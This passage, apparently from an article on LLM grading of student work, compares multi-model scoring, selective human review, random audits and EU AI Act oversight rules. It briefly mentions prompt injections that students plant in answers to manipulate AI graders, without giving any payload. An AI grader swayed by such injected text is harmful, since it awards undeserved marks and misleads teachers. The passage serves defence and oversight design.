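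Comparing scores from different models seems more promising than running one model several times. In the tests by Li, Filippov and colleagues, an injection that worked on one grader often failed on another, and a disagreement between the two would send the answer to a person. For ordinary errors, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, found that a single model often gave the same wrong score on almost every run, and that combining several models separated right scores from wrong ones much better. But different models can share a weakness, and none of these studies tested a mixed group on manipulated answers.

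### What human review costs and covers

Korthals and colleagues also measured how long human review takes. Four people marked the work of 46 students on a programming course for psychologists, which included coding exercises and open questions. The researchers then simulated a system in which three small models graded each answer and a person marked it again if the models disagreed too much. On the four assignments used for the final test, 85% to 91% of the students' grades under this system fell within the range the human graders gave, and the system saved 26% to 58% of the marking time.

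The larger model GPT-5 would have saved about 93% of grading time, with 87% of course grades within the human range. Adding two weaker models raised the share of grades within that range to 96% but cut the time saved to about 40%, because the weaker models often disagreed with GPT-5. Korthals and colleagues suggest that large reasoning models might remove the need for human oversight. Their evidence is reasonable for ordinary coursework, but it includes no answers written to fool the grader.

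The simulation may also somewhat overstate how well human review works in practice. When the system flagged an answer, the researchers replaced the model's score with an existing score from a human grader. Those same graders defined the range that counted as success, so the replacements tended to move grades into that range. The graders had also marked the answers without seeing the model's score. In a system like CHiLLER, the teacher sees the proposed mark and the words that most influenced it, which may speed up marking but could also make the teacher too quick to agree. None of these studies measures that effect.

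A school could partly address this gap by having people mark a random sample of the answers that the grader accepted with confidence. If 1% of those answers were manipulated, a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance. If the markers recognised the manipulation, the school would learn that it had a problem, but most of the undeserved marks would remain.

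The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and, as Korthals and colleagues point out, will require human oversight of them. The people in charge must be able to monitor the system, guard against trusting it too readily and override its results, but the Act doesn't require a person to mark every answer. It will also require high-risk systems to be accurate and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their output, although it is debatable whether a student taking the exam counts as one.

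These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment in force since July has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to grading, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.
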